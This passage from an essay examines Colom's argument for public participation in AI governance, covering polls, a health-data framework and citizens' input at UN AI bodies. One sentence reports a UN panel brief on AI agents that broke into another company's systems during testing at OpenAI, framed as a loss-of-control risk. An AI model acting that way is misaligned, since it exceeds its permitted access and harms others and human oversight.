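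In December 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute released a poll in which 89% supported an independent regulator, according to Mr Branding's *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), a blog that reposted the results. In 2022, 41% had chosen a regulator from a list of possible bodies. The two figures are not directly comparable, because it is much easier to approve of a regulator than to pick it ahead of the alternatives. That same December, the institute's Imogen Parker argued in *Great (public) expectations* (2025) that the British government and the EU were moving towards lighter regulation while the public wanted stricter, binding controls.

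The second wave did not repeat the questions about recruitment, so it does not update those figures. On the podcast, Colom had named jobs and public services as priorities for the institute's next research, because some uses of AI in these areas strongly affect people who are rarely represented.

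## How does Colom think the public should gain power over AI, and does the case hold?

Colom thinks the public should share in decisions about AI, starting with whether to use it for a given problem. Surveys and consultations don't give people that power. Her case is convincing when a public body is deciding whether to buy or allow a particular system. It is much weaker for the companies that build the most capable models and for global negotiations.

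### The argument

Colom has made her case in interviews, in essays with co-authors and in an academic paper on health data. Put together, they amount to an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems are the work of people, who choose what the systems are for, what data goes into them and where to use them.
2. A few companies and officials make most of these choices, and many of those who live with the consequences have no part in them.
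3. Elections and individual consent are not enough to correct this.
4. Ordinary people can judge complicated technology sensibly if they have time, good information and a chance to discuss it.
5. The public should therefore take part in decisions about AI from the earliest stage, with real power over the result.

Much of her evidence for the first two premises comes from public services. On defn, her examples included harmful algorithms used in decisions about childcare benefits and other social services in Britain, the Netherlands and Australia. For the third premise, she argued that politicians who face voters every four or five years avoid policies that are radical and hard to explain. Her example was climate policy. The argument is less obviously true of AI, since laws to regulate it are popular.

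Colom rejects the claim that the public doesn't know enough, saying that deliberation by randomly chosen groups has shown otherwise. The Citizens' Biometrics Council also coped with a technical subject. But this evidence shows only that people can form considered views, and their recommendations might still be no better than a good regulator's.

The four premises don't fully support the conclusion, because someone could accept them all and want only a tougher regulator. More people in Britain choose that option than a committee with citizens on it. Colom wants regulation too, and participation mainly adds a way to influence decisions earlier. A regulator usually examines a product after somebody has decided to build it, while Colom wants the public involved when people first ask "what problem do we want to solve with this technology?"

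Davies, Colom and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, turn this into practical advice. They wrote the essay after a symposium in Paris on public participation in AI, held just before the French government's AI summit. They think anyone planning to involve the public should first settle who takes part, at what stage and with how much power. The exercise also needs a specific target that public input could change, such as a standard, a regulation or a planned use of AI, so only drafting principles for "AI" in general is not enough.

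The essay uses Democracy Levels, a scale by Aviv Ovadya and others, to measure how much power people get. At the lower levels, the public informs a decision that a company or government makes alone. At higher levels, the public's decision is binding, and at the top the public process governs itself, which nobody has yet achieved on a large scale. Davies and colleagues rate a few early experiments by AI companies at the lower levels.

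Colom and her co-authors don't rely on official invitations alone. Workers, consumer associations and campaigners can also force their way into decisions, for example by threatening a company's reputation, and they need legal rights that protect them when they do. The essay also holds that public involvement could foster trust in AI, but gives no evidence for this. Readers who value democracy for its own sake won't need any, but a government that pays for a citizens' jury to increase trust might be disappointed.

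### Who decides about health records?

Colom's most detailed proposal is in *A polytopic approach to democratising decision-making on health data reuse*, which she wrote with Marta Poblet, a colleague at The Data Tank. The paper is about who should have a say when researchers, companies and governments want to use medical records that hospitals collected for other reasons.

Their case study is the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force on 26 March 2025. It should let patients share their records with doctors in other member states. It also lets outsiders apply to reuse records for research, innovation or policy. Every member state must set up a health data access body to judge these applications. Most of the rules on reuse apply only from March 2029, so governments still have time to decide how these bodies will involve the public.

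The usual safeguard is consent, but Colom and Poblet give two reasons why it isn't enough. First, a patient who agrees to a blood test can't also agree to a use that nobody has thought of yet. Second, data about one person affects others. If a company trains diagnostic software on thousands of blood tests, doctors may use it on people who never shared their data. The patients who consented can't consent on behalf of these people, and the software may work badly for groups missing from the data.

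Colom and Poblet therefore propose six dimensions to consider when planning how people should take part. They call the approach "polytopic", after the polytope, a geometric shape that can have any number of dimensions. The word is a metaphor, and the paper contains no mathematics.

They mention sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, as a case that needs particular care. Patients' records could improve treatment, but many patients have met discrimination and may not trust the health system. Suppose a company asks a national access body for these records to develop a diagnostic tool. The six dimensions would apply roughly like this:

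| Dimension | In this decision |
|---|---|
| Type and meaning of the data | Genetic and screening results, which also reveal something about relatives |
| Governance instrument | The EU regulation, national law, and hospitals' codes and guidelines |
| Scale | The hospital, the country and the EU |
| Model of democracy | A patients' board, a citizens' jury or a vote in parliament |
| Who participates | Patients and families, including those who distrust the health system |
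| Stage of reuse | Choosing the research question, granting access, checking the results |

Patients might help decide whether a new diagnostic tool is what they need most. A standing citizens' jury, which Colom and Poblet suggest attaching to the access bodies, could then set general conditions for commercial use. Patients could later check whether the tool had improved anyone's care. This improves on a consent form because it involves the people with most at stake before the company has fixed its plans.

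The framework helps less when people disagree. If the jury approved the request because the tool might save lives, and the patients refused because they didn't trust the company, the access body would still have to choose between them, and Colom and Poblet don't offer a rule for doing so. They chose the dimensions from their own experience, say that others could add more, and leave practical testing to future research. Even three options per dimension would give 729 combinations, so an official with a deadline would need more guidance on where to begin.

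Power is not one of the six dimensions, which is also odd given how central it is to Colom's argument. The paper discusses it under models of democracy and suggests it could be a separate dimension. Without it, an access body could fill in every row of the table and still give the public no influence.

The paper's most encouraging evidence is from France, where a citizens' committee on digital health made 52 recommendations in 2024 on bringing the European rules into French law. The government included at least half of them in its strategies. Most consultations achieve less, although a recommendation in a strategy may not change what hospitals do. The process was less open at the European level. The European Patients' Forum, which represents 78 organisations, complained that the EU had not consulted patients enough on how the system would give access to data or let people opt out. Donia,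 Hoeyer and colleagues note that the regulation attracted little attention while the EU was developing it, despite its controversial elements.

### Citizens at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and others discuss it. Davies and Colom (2025) made a request of each body in *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, an article for Tech Policy Press. Tim Davies is research director at Connected by Data, a British campaign for communities to have more say over data and AI.

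They wanted the panel to cover AI's social and environmental effects and public attitudes to AI, and to include members with expertise in these subjects. The panel could invite research on public attitudes, report the reliable findings, and encourage work on people whom researchers have neglected. For the Dialogue, they wanted a permanent way for the public to be heard in the meetings.

The model for both bodies is climate policy, where a scientific panel, the IPCC, informs the annual COP summits. Davies and Colom argue that those summits have suffered from not involving people who live with the effects of climate change. But the precedent for a permanent citizens' track was only a proposal, which they expected campaigners to raise at COP30 in Brazil a few weeks later. Climate summits had included experiments with citizens' input, but Davies and Colom don't show that any of them changed what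 governments agreed.

The authors had more to go on for the practical side. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* had set out five ways to organise such a process:

- citizens' reviews of AI summits and scientific reports
- an independent global assembly
- linked discussions in many countries
- online tools that gather and combine people's views
- AI as a topic in deliberations that others are already running

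Linked local discussions would probably reach the widest range of people. An online process would miss many of the people Colom met in Busia, who couldn't count on having a working phone.

The UN has since met part of the first request. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 40 members, most of them computer scientists, but it also includes Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online, and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. The journalist Maria Ressa is co-chair. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, has seven domains, which cover the environment, human rights and democracy, but public attitudes are not one of them. The panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, dealt with AI agents that broke into another company's systems during testing at OpenAI, according to the panel's press release,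 *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives over 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries. The organisers had consulted widely. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

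These were mostly organisations, though, and Davies and Colom had asked for students, farmers and truck drivers. Five coalitions of these organisations complained of gaps in the representation of marginalised groups, according to the Balkan Civil Society Development Network.

On the second day, campaigners launched a Citizens' Track on AI at a roundtable that Connected by Data (2026) organised with the Ada Lovelace Institute and others. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* describes the roundtable as an official side event. Davies wrote the white paper behind the track with Octavia Field Reid, Susan Oman and R. Wilson, and introduces it in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. Colom is not an author, but the paper develops the idea she and Davies had put forward. It proposes "docking points", places in official meetings where leaders would have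 to consider the results of public deliberations from around the world.

The UN has not adopted this. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the Co-Chairs found that participants' views were converging, and a permanent role for citizens is not among them. The closest is a call for "multistakeholder engagement", which the UN could satisfy by inviting more organisations. Campaigners can try again at the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

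Success there would still bring limited power. Aneja and Gupta point out that the Dialogue can't enforce anything and that the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, stayed out or took little part. Governments also disagreed about basic principles. According to EJIL: Talk!, the statement from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to rest on human rights law.

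### Will anyone listen?

Governments often ask for the public's views on AI and then do little with them. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied three official calls for comment. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Academics sent more than half of the Colombian submissions. None of the governments publicised its call widely, and officials did not appear to respond to the comments.

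The results of these calls suggest that asking for advice doesn't make officials want it. They don't show that citizens' juries fail, because anyone could answer the calls and nobody had to learn or discuss anything first. A jury's advice may be better considered, but officials can ignore it just as easily. In *Connected Conversation*, Steele reports a similar worry from Connor Dunlop, then at the Ada Lovelace Institute, who found policymakers reluctant to go beyond ordinary consultation.

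Worse, officials or companies may practise participation-washing, which means involving the public to make a decision look legitimate without letting them affect it. In *From inclusion to illusion*, Corsi, Melis and colleagues conclude from earlier research that most participation in AI is consultative, and that it often merely legitimises choices already made. Their paper is conceptual and adds no new cases, but Colom shares the concern. Davies and colleagues write that involving the public badly is worse than not involving it.

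They propose focusing on a particular decision and tying public involvement to an institution that can make that decision. They cite Paris, where the city council has a permanent citizens' assembly that can propose legislation, monitor the city's policies, and could take up the use of AI in public services. This is a good answer for governments willing to share power, but it doesn't explain why an unwilling one would agree.

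Gaining power over companies is harder. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab was planning an online discussion of AI agents with several companies and thousands of people in the United States and India. Davies and Colom thought such projects could help fund public deliberation, but also saw a risk that companies would co-opt it. When the defn hosts asked how to make companies listen, Colom suggested that public bodies could refuse to buy technology that had not passed certain tests, that workers could organise, and that companies could learn to see the benefits of involving people. She admitted that the last idea might sound naive.

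The first suggestion is the strongest. A council buying software to assess welfare claims can refuse to sign until claimants have examined it. Lucia Errandonea, who works on a Spanish participation project, would involve them earlier. In the discussion that Steele summarises, she proposed that authorities ask affected people whether a service needs AI at all before inviting bids. But purchasing rules give the public little power over general chatbots, because the companies behind them can afford to lose a council's business. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that over a billion people use conversational AI every week.

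### Time and money

Good deliberation is slow. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017, and the referendum followed in May 2018. A panel that took as long to assess an AI model would probably report after the developer had replaced it.

Davies and colleagues accept that public involvement "can't be everywhere, all the time", and advise choosing the points where it would have most influence. That makes sense for questions that change slowly. For example, a new model doesn't much change the question of whether a computer should be able to refuse someone a benefit without a person reading the claim. For urgent decisions about a new model's safety, a regulator with technical staff is a better choice, perhaps working under rules that citizens helped to write.

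Others have answered the point about cost more directly. At the discussion that Steele describes, Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data proposed standing panels that governments could consult on important decisions without recruiting and training new people each time. The London borough of Newham set up a permanent citizens' assembly in 2021. However, panel members who serve for long become insiders and stop resembling the people they represent.

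At the same meeting, Dunlop raised another problem, one that more money wouldn't solve. Companies in several countries may each contribute to one AI system, so it is hard to find the points where the public could make a difference. Colom and Poblet can help map those points, but a citizens' jury in one country has no authority over a supplier in another.

### Who gave them a mandate?

Fifty people chosen by lot may resemble the population, but the public didn't elect them and can't vote them out. Corsi and colleagues list this lack of accountability among the standard criticisms of participation, along with doubts about how well such groups represent society's different interests.

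Ireland is the best answer to the objection that members of a citizens' assembly have no mandate. Its assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, a parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and 66% of voters then approved the change. The members needed no mandate because they only advised the parliament and voters who made the decision. Colom's work with Davies and colleagues fits this model because it presents deliberation as a way to strengthen representative democracy.

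It fits less well with their wish to move up the Democracy Levels. Making a jury's decision binding would stop officials from ignoring it, but would also let a small unelected group decide for everyone else. Colom and her co-authors don't resolve this conflict. A reasonable compromise is to require officials to respond publicly to each recommendation and give reasons for any they reject, while leaving the final decision to people voters can remove.

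No such arrangement exists for the whole world. In 2021 organisers chose about 100 people by lottery for a Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis, which met online and presented a declaration at the COP26 summit in Glasgow. Colom mentioned it on defn as a model for a people's assembly on data and AI. But the COP26 negotiators had no duty to act on the declaration, and there was no world parliament or referendum to take it further. A citizens' panel at the UN Dialogue would be in the same position, so it could fairly ask for no more than a public reply.
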